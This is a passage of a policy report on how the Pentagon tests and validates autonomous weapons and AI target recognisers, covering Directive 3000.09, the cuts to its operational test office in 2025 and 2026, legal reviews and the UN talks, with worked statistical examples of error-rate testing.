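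Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado and found that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures. The Defense Science Board found that the military IFF system as a whole had performed very poorly, and that many training exercises had already shown this. The Board was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support to get it fixed. The Pentagon had therefore sent the equipment to war even though exercises had revealed the problem.

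The Board also found that batteries, ships and radar aircraft shared far less information than planners assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". It also criticised how crews used the Patriot. The system ran largely automatically, and instructors had taught operators to trust it. That suits a heavy missile attack, when people cannot keep up, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties around them. The Board's summary doesn't describe the Patriot's pre-war tests, but testers would learn little about how the system treats thousands of friendly aircraft from a test built around a heavy missile attack.

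Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the coalition controlled the sky, so almost any aircraft in it was American or British. He said that if the Patriot could not distinguish a missile from an aeroplane, its crews needed much stricter rules for opening fire.

The Board describes eleven engagements, nine against real missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Yet only about one friendly sortie in 20,000 ended in a shootdown. Testers using the formula from the X-62A flights would have needed about 60,000 flights without a mistake to show that the rate was below one in 20,000, more than the coalition flew in the whole war.

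Engineers can trace the Patriot's rules only if they have a record of the inputs, and the Board wrote that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

The Board's remedy was to give operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. More control would help only if operators also got better information. A person who sees only the computer's conclusion and has a minute to act has little basis for overruling it.

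### What the directive requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required "rigorous" verification and validation, realistic testing, and designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps these requirements. It adds a working group to support the officials who review weapons, and applies the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020.

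Paul Scharre, whose account of the Marines and the robot appears above, annotated the new text for the Washington think tank CNAS (2023). He noted that the phrase about human judgment had not changed, and that changing it would have been very significant because it is central to the American position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch agreed that the revision was not radical, but criticised it for that reason.

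The directive requires the Pentagon to test autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons however it buys them. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against opponents who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. They must also show with sufficient confidence that it will finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, will break off or get more input from an operator, and that it is robust enough to keep failures rare and limit the harm they do.

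The directive defines failure broadly, with human error, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the possible causes. If a recogniser attacks a decoy, the developer therefore cannot claim that the weapon worked. Under the definition, reducing failures means reducing them to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission. This is sensible, because a weapon that never fired would make no unintended attacks but would be useless. However, the directive doesn't define "acceptable".

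Some weapons also need two rounds of approval by senior officials. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve them before formal development. The same officials must approve them again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

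Many weapons are exempt from this senior review, though not from testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- autonomous weapons that operators supervise while they defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if the targets are equipment and not people
- similar supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would probably include a jammer like the ones DARPA developed in BLADE and ARC

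A Patriot battery defending an airfield appears to fall under the second exemption. The exemption is practical because a base under missile attack needs a fast defence and crews have used such systems for decades. But under it, the three senior officials would not have to review the kind of weapon that shot down the Tornado and the Hornet.

### Taking a loitering weapon through the process

In a hypothetical case, the Army wants a small drone that carries a warhead, circles over an area for half an hour, and dives on any missile launcher that its machine-learning model detects.

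If an operator has already chosen a particular launcher and the drone only has to home in on it, the drone is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. It can still qualify if it finds the launcher after take-off, provided that crews use tactics designed to ensure that nothing else is likely to be in view when its sensor switches on. If the operator chooses only an area and the class "launchers", the drone is autonomous. A drone with both modes needs the review. A commander who receives the semi-autonomous version needs approval to use it autonomously later, unless that use is itself exempt.

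None of the exemptions fits a drone that hunts launchers, so its sponsors take the design to the three officials for review before formal development. The officials check that the design limits each attack in time and place, accounts for risks to other vehicles, and comes with a test plan and a preliminary legal review. They are judging a plan at this stage, because the recogniser may not exist in its final form yet.

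**Testing the weapon.** Testers have to show that the recogniser is robust "according to design requirements", so the result depends heavily on who wrote the requirements. Suppose the drone passes 100 vehicles that are not launchers on each flight. If one programme manager accepts a wrongful attack on one flight in 20, the recogniser may wrongly flag one such vehicle in 2,000. Testers can demonstrate this with about 6,000 different vehicles and no false alarms. If a second manager accepts a wrongful attack on only one flight in 1,000, the limit is one vehicle in 100,000, and testers need about 300,000 vehicles. The directive sets no numerical limit that would stop the first manager from submitting her weapon for approval.

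She would still have to persuade the reviewers, who can refuse. The directive also makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy. So someone in the Pentagon is supposed to be working out such numbers, but the directive doesn't include them.

Before approving the drone for use, the officials check the test results, the training, the operator's controls and a full legal review. They also check that someone will monitor the drone for changes in its surroundings, its data or its use. This monitoring requirement directly addresses distribution shift and is one of the best provisions in the directive.

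The tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Quick reprogramming is useful after a failure, but it leaves less time for the rigorous testing that the directive also requires. If engineers retrain the recogniser overnight, they have only a few hours to find out whether it has become worse at something else.

After initial operational testing, Directive 3000.09 requires any change to the system to be tested enough to confirm that it has not degraded "critical safety features". This would apply, for example, if the enemy started fitting fuel drums to its launchers and engineers retrained the recogniser on new images. The directive doesn't list these features. A narrow reading might include only the abort command and the limits on time and place, and leave out the recogniser's false-alarm rate.

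The directive also provides for extra tests when a change creates a new "operating state", which it defines as a variable or vector reflecting the system's status. This definition works well for programmed software, which may gain a new mode between searching and attacking. But a weapon with a retrained recogniser can keep the same modes and still attack different vehicles. Testers could treat the recogniser's parameters as part of the state, but then every retraining would create a new state and call for extra tests.

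The drone needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. Moving it to a forest could meet that test. Retraining is harder to classify, because the network may have the same design but entirely different parameters. A reasonable rule would require a review if the old and new versions' outputs on the same large set of images differed by more than an agreed amount, but the directive has no such rule.

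When there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, including both approvals and the checks that go with them. The service must still test the weapon and review its legality, but no panel of senior officials has to look at the test results before troops use it.

### What a tester can measure

The easiest requirements to check mostly concern procedure. The table sorts some of the main requirements by whether two honest testers with the same evidence would have to reach the same answer.

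| Requirement | Would two testers have to agree? |
|---|---|
| Senior officials approve the weapon before development and before fielding | Yes, from the signatures |
| Lawyers complete a review | Yes, that they completed it |
| The weapon breaks off outside its limits of time and area | Yes, once a commander sets the limits |
| Operators have clear procedures to turn functions off | Mostly, by watching trained crews |
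| The weapon works against realistic countermeasures | No, because testers choose the countermeasures |
| Engineers can reprogram it with "sufficient rapidity" | No, because the directive gives no time |
| Tests provide "sufficient confidence" | No, because the directive gives no error rate or confidence level |
| People exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | No |

Some of this vagueness is reasonable. A missile that defends a ship in mid-ocean and a drone that hunts vehicles near a town should not have the same permitted error rate, and the directive ties the standard of testing to the possible consequences of a mistake. The directive could still require each programme to state an acceptable rate of unintended attacks for its weapon before testing starts, which would prevent a manager from choosing the rate after seeing the results.

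The directive has a further gap for learned components. The under secretary for research oversees "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements". For the AI, the corresponding task is to write testable requirements that put the Pentagon's ethical principles into practice. One principle is that AI should be reliable within "explicit, well-defined uses", which testers could quantify. Others, such as exercising appropriate care, are much harder to test.

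The directive doesn't require the Pentagon to publish the results of senior reviews, so outsiders can't learn from past approvals what "sufficient confidence" has meant in practice.

### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

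The memorandum gives some idea of what an updated directive may contain. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* reports that AI for national security must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and that agencies must test it for security and reliability. Neither these terms nor the directive sets an error rate. The same analysis suggests that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the memorandum also directs the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command". A drone could meet that requirement by following its orders and still mistake a bus for a launcher.

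Analysts disagree about how much the definitions need to change. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The current directive applies only to weapon systems, so a program that only recommends targets may be exempt from its testing rules even if officers accept nearly every recommendation. Just Security argued in July for updating the existing definitions instead of overhauling them. CSIS has the stronger argument on testing, since a wrong recommendation can lead to the same attack as a wrong decision by a drone. But the wider definition would also cover much ordinary command software, and the three reviewing officials can properly examine only a limited number of systems.

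The Pentagon had already revised another document that affects how it might use such weapons. Its new targeting doctrine, approved in April, states that the speed of war and opponents' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That is compatible with the doctrine, which describes a possible future, but it is not a promise about what the next directive will allow.

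### Bills in Congress

The Pentagon can rewrite a directive without a vote in Congress, so a law would be more durable. The Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a statutory version in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, which it finished marking up on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill would require the Pentagon to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment" and design and use weapons so that commanders and operators keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

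If the bill became law with these words, a later revision of the directive could not drop them. The bill would add little to what testers have to show, because its main phrase comes from the directive and is one of the hardest to measure. "Ultimate human responsibility" is perhaps easier to satisfy than human judgment, since an officer can be responsible for a weapon she had no chance to stop.

Section 917 of the committee's bill would also allow a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the command would have its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. A specialised command could develop the skills and test ranges needed for weapons that use machine learning. But it would also be testing the weapons that justify its budget, so its results would need an independent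 check. The provision was only in the Senate's version, and in October it was unclear whether the final law would include it.

### Legal reviews and the British rules

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Many countries, including Britain, are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that the Pentagon intends to buy or modify.

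Legal reviewers have traditionally looked at what a weapon does by design, such as whether its bullets cause unnecessary suffering. For the launcher-hunting drone, the main question is whether a commander can direct it at military targets and not at civilian ones, which depends on its error rates. The recogniser in the first example did much worse in wooded country than on the range, and a lawyer who saw only the range result might approve the weapon for use anywhere. She could do better by approving it only for the tested conditions and reviewing it again before an army used it in a forest.

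Article 36 does not specify a review method or an acceptable error rate, and it does not require states to publish the result of a review. Two states could therefore review the same drone in good faith and reach opposite conclusions.

Reviewers are also getting less time in at least one area, counter-drone weapons. In a September 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for legal reviews of these weapons within 10 days of receiving the required information, according to ExecutiveGov. He also told commanders to weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using the weapon. If a weapon uses machine learning to recognise targets, 10 days is enough only if the required information includes error rates from places like the one where troops will use the weapon.

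Britain's equivalent of the American rule on human judgment is in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the Ministry of Defence's directive on AI. Its standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website. A wider British policy document refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with clear human responsibility.

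Oversight is arguably less demanding than judgment. A supervisor who watches ten drones and can stop any of them has oversight, but may make no judgment about a particular target unless she notices something wrong. The word "appropriate" matters more than the choice between "oversight" and "judgment", because in both countries it leaves the amount of human involvement to whoever applies the rule. Testers could make either standard measurable by running trials in which some of the weapon's choices are wrong and counting how many the operator stops in time. A supervisor who stops only 3 of 20 wrong attacks provides little effective oversight.

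### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its members held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement that year. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on one, but did not get them.

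The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker compromise. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

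About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. A treaty made outside the convention would not need the objectors' consent, but it also wouldn't bind them, and they include some of the leading developers of these weapons.

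The experts' mandate matters for validation because an instrument could require testing, impose prohibitions, or do both. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

### Testing duties or prohibitions

One argument for relying on testing is that autonomous weapons can save lives. In 2003 the Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. A ban on every weapon that can select and engage targets without further human action could take away such defences. Requiring tests lets a state keep the weapons that work and reject the rest. The requirement also covers semi-autonomous weapons. A ban on autonomous weapons would miss these, even though a pilot may act on the same recogniser's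 mistakes.

The argument from speed in the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine is weaker here. If opponents' weapons act faster than people can, that is a reason to want autonomous weapons, but not evidence that anyone can validate them. A faster war also leaves less time to notice when a validated weapon has started to fail.

Supporters of prohibitions make two objections, only one of which is about evidence. The ICRC points out that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable in a way that a bullet is not. Better testing could answer this for some weapons. If a drone attacked only ships of a certain size in an area closed to civilian traffic, testers might be able to put a firm limit on its mistakes. This would be much harder for the launcher hunter, because its errors depend on decoys, nets and vehicles that may not exist until the war starts.

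The other objection, which no test result can answer, is that people should make decisions about life and death. Even if trials proved that a drone made half as many mistakes as pilots, someone who believes a machine should never decide to kill a person would still object. Human Rights Watch, which judged the 2023 directive inadequate, raises ethical and accountability concerns as well as legal and security ones, so better testing would address only part of its case.

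Officials could apply the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people largely by reading a weapon's specification, because its designers have to decide what it is meant to attack. The ban would rule out a class of weapon without anyone having to estimate an error rate, though it would not prevent a weapon designed to hunt launchers from mistaking a bus for one. The ICRC's other proposed ban, on unpredictable weapons, would need a test of unpredictability. If states didn't agree on one, each could declare its own weapons predictable, just as each can now declare that its tests gave sufficient confidence.

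Those who want restrictions currently have the stronger argument about the launcher-hunting drone. The drone's supporters would have to name an acceptable rate of wrongful attacks, then show that the drone meets it where an army will use it and against an opponent trying to cause errors. The directive would let them try, but it wouldn't require them to publish the rate, and a waiver would let them field the drone before senior officials had examined the evidence.

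## The Pentagon's overhaul of testing in 2025 and 2026

Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to test autonomous weapons thoroughly, but several organisations with different interests share the work. In February 2025 one of them published detailed guidance on testing AI. Three months later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the civilian staff of another, the office that independently checks operational tests. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy that put speed first.

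### Who tests what

If the Army were buying the launcher recogniser from the earlier examples, its programme office and the contractor would do much of the developmental testing. The programme manager has good reason to find faults early, but she also has a budget and a schedule to keep, and a bad result late in the project can threaten both.

The Army Test and Evaluation Command would run the operational tests. The Navy and the Air Force have similar agencies. All three agencies are separate from the programme offices, but each belongs to the service that wants the weapon.

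GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) explains that two Pentagon offices oversee the services' testing. The developmental testing office, under the under secretary for research and engineering, helps oversee test plans and wrote the 2025 guidebook. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sets policy for operational tests and must by law approve the operational test plans of the largest programmes. POGO, a watchdog group in Washington, adds in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* that DOT&E's staff confirm that the services carried out the planned tests, then evaluate the results. The director reports to Congress as well as to the secretary of defense, which makes it harder for a service to hide a bad result.

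The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has the main responsibility for AI across the Pentagon. It publishes a framework for testing AI and oversees the department's principles for responsible AI. It now comes under the under secretary for research and engineering as well. In October 2026 Soldier Systems (2026) carried an announcement from a new Super Intelligence Office. This office supports the same programmes, so it is probably the same office under another name.

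### A test plan for one recogniser

According to the Department of Defense guidebook, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components because their outputs are hard to predict and developers change them so often that a test result may describe a version no longer in use. The guidebook therefore recommends involving testers from the start of development, writing testable requirements, supplementing physical tests with mathematical proofs, and using early results to decide how troops should use the system.

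The testers would begin with the requirement for the recogniser. "Identifies launchers reliably" is useless because no result could contradict it. A better requirement might be that the recogniser must find 85% of launchers and wrongly flag no more than one in 1,000 other vehicles, in both open and wooded country.

The guidebook also tells testers to check whether the test is feasible. By the earlier calculation, showing a false-alarm rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 different vehicles without a false alarm. If the Army can only get 300, the best it can show is a rate below one in 100. It can then pay for more data, accept a weaker guarantee, or change how soldiers will use the recogniser, for instance by having an analyst confirm every report. All three options are much cheaper before the Army signs a contract, which is a good reason to involve testers early.

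The AI office's framework has four areas: the model, its integration into a larger system, the people who use it, and operational testing. A plan for the recogniser might fill them in like this:

| Area | What testers would do | What they would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Run it on labelled images that its developers have never had | Misses and false alarms, counted separately for each kind of ground and radar angle |
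| Integration | Connect it to the real radar and the aircraft's own processor | Delays, and any answers that differ from those in the laboratory |
| People | Give analysts the same images with and without the recogniser | Time per image, real alarms ignored and false alarms accepted |
| Operational testing | Have soldiers look for vehicles that an opposing team has hidden | Launchers found and false reports, before and after the opposing team changes its methods |

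Proofs would suit the simplest parts of the system. An engineer might prove, for example, that the software always sends an image to an analyst if the radar angle is outside the tested range.

Testers also have to choose which conditions to test. Suppose they care about four: open or wooded ground, a shallow or steep radar angle, bare or netted vehicles, and dry ground or snow. That makes 16 combinations. A standard statistical design can estimate the average effect of each condition from only eight, provided the conditions don't interact in complicated ways. But if the recogniser fails in just one of the 16, and each is equally likely to be the one, the eight-combination plan has an even chance of missing it. Testers should spend some of the time they save deliberately searching for failures.

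The guidebook treats testing as continuous, so the plan continues after the Army issues the recogniser. After each retraining, engineers could run regression tests overnight, add newly collected images, and repeat the tests with analysts and soldiers if many answers had changed.

A programme manager can ignore most of this because the guidebook is test guidance, which GAO notes is generally optional, whereas Pentagon test policies require action.

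### The cuts to the operational test office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate any functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian workforce. His memo ended contractor support within seven days, removed all but one of its senior executive posts, and projected savings of $300 million a year, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The projected savings equal about 0.17% of the nearly $180 billion the Pentagon requested for research, development and testing in fiscal 2026.

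Published figures for the size of the cut vary. The table uses staffing data from GAO's June 2026 review, *Weapon Systems Testing*, with totals added.

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
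| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126 posts, 106 of them filled, so GAO's table may omit some posts. Both sources give 30 as the lowest figure. The office therefore lost between two-thirds and three-quarters of its civilian posts and had regained 15 by January.

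DOT&E also dropped programmes from its oversight list, which shrank from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO attributes this fall of about a third to several factors. The number of posts in the four warfare areas fell faster, from 62 to 28, so each post now covers about six programmes instead of four.

DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

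The officers have an interest in the office's size, and they were describing a risk rather than a known case of a weapon reaching troops with a fault they had missed. But losing expertise is a serious problem, particularly for learned systems. A reviewer of the recogniser's test plan has to notice that the range has no trees and know why that matters in a radar image, which an officer who has moved over from ships may not do.

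Many new weapons are outside DOT&E's oversight. The middle tier of acquisition is a fast route for prototypes and for weapons that a service hopes to field within about five years. In February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on this route. The services can still test the others themselves, but action officers worried that a service could choose the middle tier to avoid operational tests that the law would otherwise require. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to make DOT&E's oversight of the middle tier explicit.

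In a letter to Hegseth published in August, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) said that the Pentagon had still not provided any analysis to justify the reorganisation. In June, a year after the cuts, DOT&E was analysing its own workforce and workload because Congress had asked about them.

### What the office still assesses

DOT&E still covers a wide range of equipment. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, has entries on the F-35 fighter, the Aegis combat system, the Navy's MQ-25 drone, small drones that Army aircraft launch in flight, and the Army's payroll software. Carroll Quade, then performing the duties of director, wrote that the office had maintained its objectivity and independence.

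Quade also supported Hegseth's changes to how the Pentagon buys weapons. He wanted to greatly reduce, "if not eliminate", the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, and to use data from all three as well as from early use by troops. He argued for more simulation, since live tests cannot cover every combat scenario, but said testers must keep comparing its predictions with physical tests.

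Sharing data makes sense for a learned system, because demonstrating a low error rate takes so many trials. But combining results from different conditions can be misleading. Suppose a contractor tests the recogniser on 2,700 trucks in open country without a false alarm, and the Army then tests it on 300 trucks in woods and gets three. The combined rate of three in 3,000 appears to meet the required one in 1,000, but the rate in the woods is one in 100. The job of DOT&E's reviewers is to insist on seeing the two results separately, and they need time to read the data.

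### The January 2026 strategy

The Pentagon's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, released in January 2026, aims to speed up AI development across the department, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, the strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements unless they are in statute. The strategy also required the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable commercial AI models, within 30 days of release, according to the same commentary.

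The board cannot waive DOT&E's legal duty to approve operational test plans for the largest programmes. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not a statute, so the board appears able to waive its testing rules.

The 30-day target applies to general-purpose models such as chatbots, not target recognisers, and it allows enough time for some useful tests. If a new model mishandles one task in 200 that the old one did correctly, a run of 600 tasks has a 95% chance of showing at least one such error. The model can finish the run in a few hours, but if an expert needs ten minutes to check each answer, the checking takes 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. The Pentagon could meet the deadline if it had several experts ready for each release.

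War on the Rocks doubts that the Pentagon has the resources it needs for testing. The responsible-AI staff began to build clearer test processes in the spring of 2026, then lost people to a resignation scheme and an order to return to the office. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09 and called for reliable and controllable AI, but it did not name an office to check for these qualities or direct any funding. It also called for standard test methods and a reserve of outside experts, which would help if Congress paid for them.

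According to the commentary, the Pentagon missed the strategy's July deadline for initial demonstrations of priority AI projects.

### The case for speed

In a speech at SpaceX in January, Hegseth complained that the Pentagon worked on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years", as KJZZ reports. He said the danger of moving too slowly outweighed the effects of "imperfect alignment".

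Pentagon development is slow. GAO found in 2025 that major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years in 2019. A programme of that length has room for a year of testing on an aircraft that will keep the same wings for decades. But if software changes every month, the version tested will be out of date before a year-long test ends. War on the Rocks, though critical of the strategy, notes that security approval to run software on a government network can take 12 to 18 months, while AI companies may update their models every few weeks. In November 2025 Hegseth issued another memo, which directed the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements.

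The case is also moral, since soldiers may die while a system that could protect them is still being tested. In an example with invented numbers, a recogniser that helps crews shoot down attack drones would save five lives a month, so 30 people would die during six months of testing who could have been saved. A hidden fault would kill 100 people before anyone withdrew the system, and testing would find such a fault four times in five. If the fault exists, testing saves 80 lives on average, so the delay is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 30/80, or about 38%.

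If testers could do equally good work in one month, the delay would lead to five deaths, and testing would be worthwhile for any chance of a fault above about 6%. The argument is a much better reason to speed up tests than to skip them. It also requires a rough estimate of how likely a fault is, which is hard to make for a new learned system before testing. And delay endangers soldiers waiting for a defence against drones, while a faulty defence may mostly harm bystanders.

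Testing may not be the main cause of the delays, either. GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal mine". Programmes begin with optimistic assumptions, and a test later shows that the weapon doesn't perform as promised. The schedule then slips, and managers blame the test. With less testing, the fault would remain and troops would have to discover it.

### Faster tools and experienced testers

Douglas Schmidt and Nickolas Guertin, DOT&E's two most recent directors before the cuts, accept much of the case for speed. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025), they propose testing each software change as developers make it and using AI to coordinate tests across many laboratories. They would also let front-line units try small updates against computer-generated scenarios, as long as the units could reverse the updates.

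The two former directors object that the Pentagon removed experienced testers before it had automated tools good enough to replace them, so it could end up with neither. They point out that carmakers already test a great deal in simulation, but a car's software connects to a limited set of things. A military drone may have to exchange data with ships and aircraft from several contractors while an enemy jams the links. Few projects have shown that automated methods can test that realistically. The tools also need validating, and the former directors don't want an opaque algorithm to certify a weapon without human judgement.

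They argue that less testing can also slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a weapon whose limits nobody has described. This is plausible, though they give no measured example. They also warn that some commanders may make the opposite mistake and trust an impressive demonstration.

Both men once ran the office they are defending, so they are not neutral about its value. But their proposal is easier to justify than either Hegseth's cuts or a return to the old system. An automated test can run the recogniser on 10,000 images overnight, but it still takes someone who knows the radar and the place where the Army is about to fight to decide that none of the images resembles that place.

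### Testing in shorter cycles

GAO's December 2025 report describes four practices that faster testing would require, drawn from companies that develop complex products quickly: involving testers in early decisions, testing in repeated short cycles, using digital models of the product, and regularly asking users what they think. One such model is a digital twin, a computer copy of a particular machine that engineers keep updating to match the real one.

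In a short cycle, the contractor might deliver a new version of the recogniser every six weeks. Testers would run it on fresh images, a few soldiers would try it, and the results would guide the next version. The Army would learn about the problem with trees in the second month instead of the third year.

GAO found that the Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases contained some of these practices. The policies for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, mostly lacked them, as did the test strategies and other key documents of the programmes GAO selected for review. Testers may also have trouble getting the digital models. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that Air Force officials working on the T-7A, a new training jet, struggled to get such data on time and to transfer large files under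 the security rules.

GAO made 13 recommendations, mainly about changing test policies, and the Pentagon fully agreed with seven. The Navy rejected one that would have required test plans to explain how testers get continuing input from users. It said its policy already told programmes to work with fleet operators, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. GAO listed all 13 as still open in March 2026. The Pentagon and the services planned to finish the policy changes between the end of 2026 and January 2028, by which time a recogniser on a six-week cycle would have gone through about 15 more versions.

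Short cycles can also inflate a score, as choosing the best of 180 combinations did in the earlier example with simulated training images. Suppose developers produce 20 versions of the recogniser, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and test each on a different set of 400 images. By chance alone, the best score will typically be nearly 93%. If the Army picks that version and quotes its score, it overstates the accuracy by almost 3 percentage points. It can avoid this by keeping back some images for one final test of the chosen version. Digital twins are also limited, because even an accurate model of an American radar doesn't include decoys the enemy has yet to introduce.

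### Ten AI projects

For its October 2026 report, GAO surveyed ten Pentagon components, such as military services and defence agencies, about one selected AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition. As mentioned earlier, six officials reported operational risks and three were unsure about monitoring. Four said that their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets.

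A 2021 memo sets out six tenets, which cover matters such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. GAO's Alissa Czyz said that people who build AI in the Pentagon understand them to be important, but the tenets are not a binding instruction.

The survey is too small to show how common these problems are. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, so ten projects are under 3% of them, and GAO did not choose the ten at random. Even in a random sample, a result of four out of ten would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true share between 12% and 74%, and three out of ten with a share between 7% and 65%.

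The survey answers also need careful interpretation. A team that identified a risk did part of its job, and the other four teams may have found none or may not have looked. An official who didn't know about a monitoring plan may have had a colleague who wrote one, and some projects were too early to be expected to have a complete plan. The survey does show that, in at least three projects, an official involved in the work could not say whether anyone would watch for failures in service, which is a serious gap for any learned system.

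The AI office's Responsible AI Division, which should help such teams, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were unfinished in April. A council where the services could compare problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because the division's staff were busy writing guidance on generative AI. Four components told GAO that joint work could have eased difficulties they had in that period. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, the council could, for example, resolve differences in how offices interpret the same guidance.

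GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a formal charter and address the division's staffing, and the Pentagon agreed to both. It had done neither by 22 October, eight days after the report came out. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the empty posts while the AI office was reorganising. The division had three people in post in February, or one for every 126 of the 378 reported uses.

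## Replicator and Ukraine's drones: fielding first and correcting in use

A plan for monitoring a weapon in service matters most when an army issues the weapon early and expects to find its faults in use. The United States began moving towards this approach with cheap drones in 2023, with the Replicator initiative. Ukraine has had less choice, because its soldiers need drones too urgently to wait for a long test programme.

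### From Replicator to a drone command

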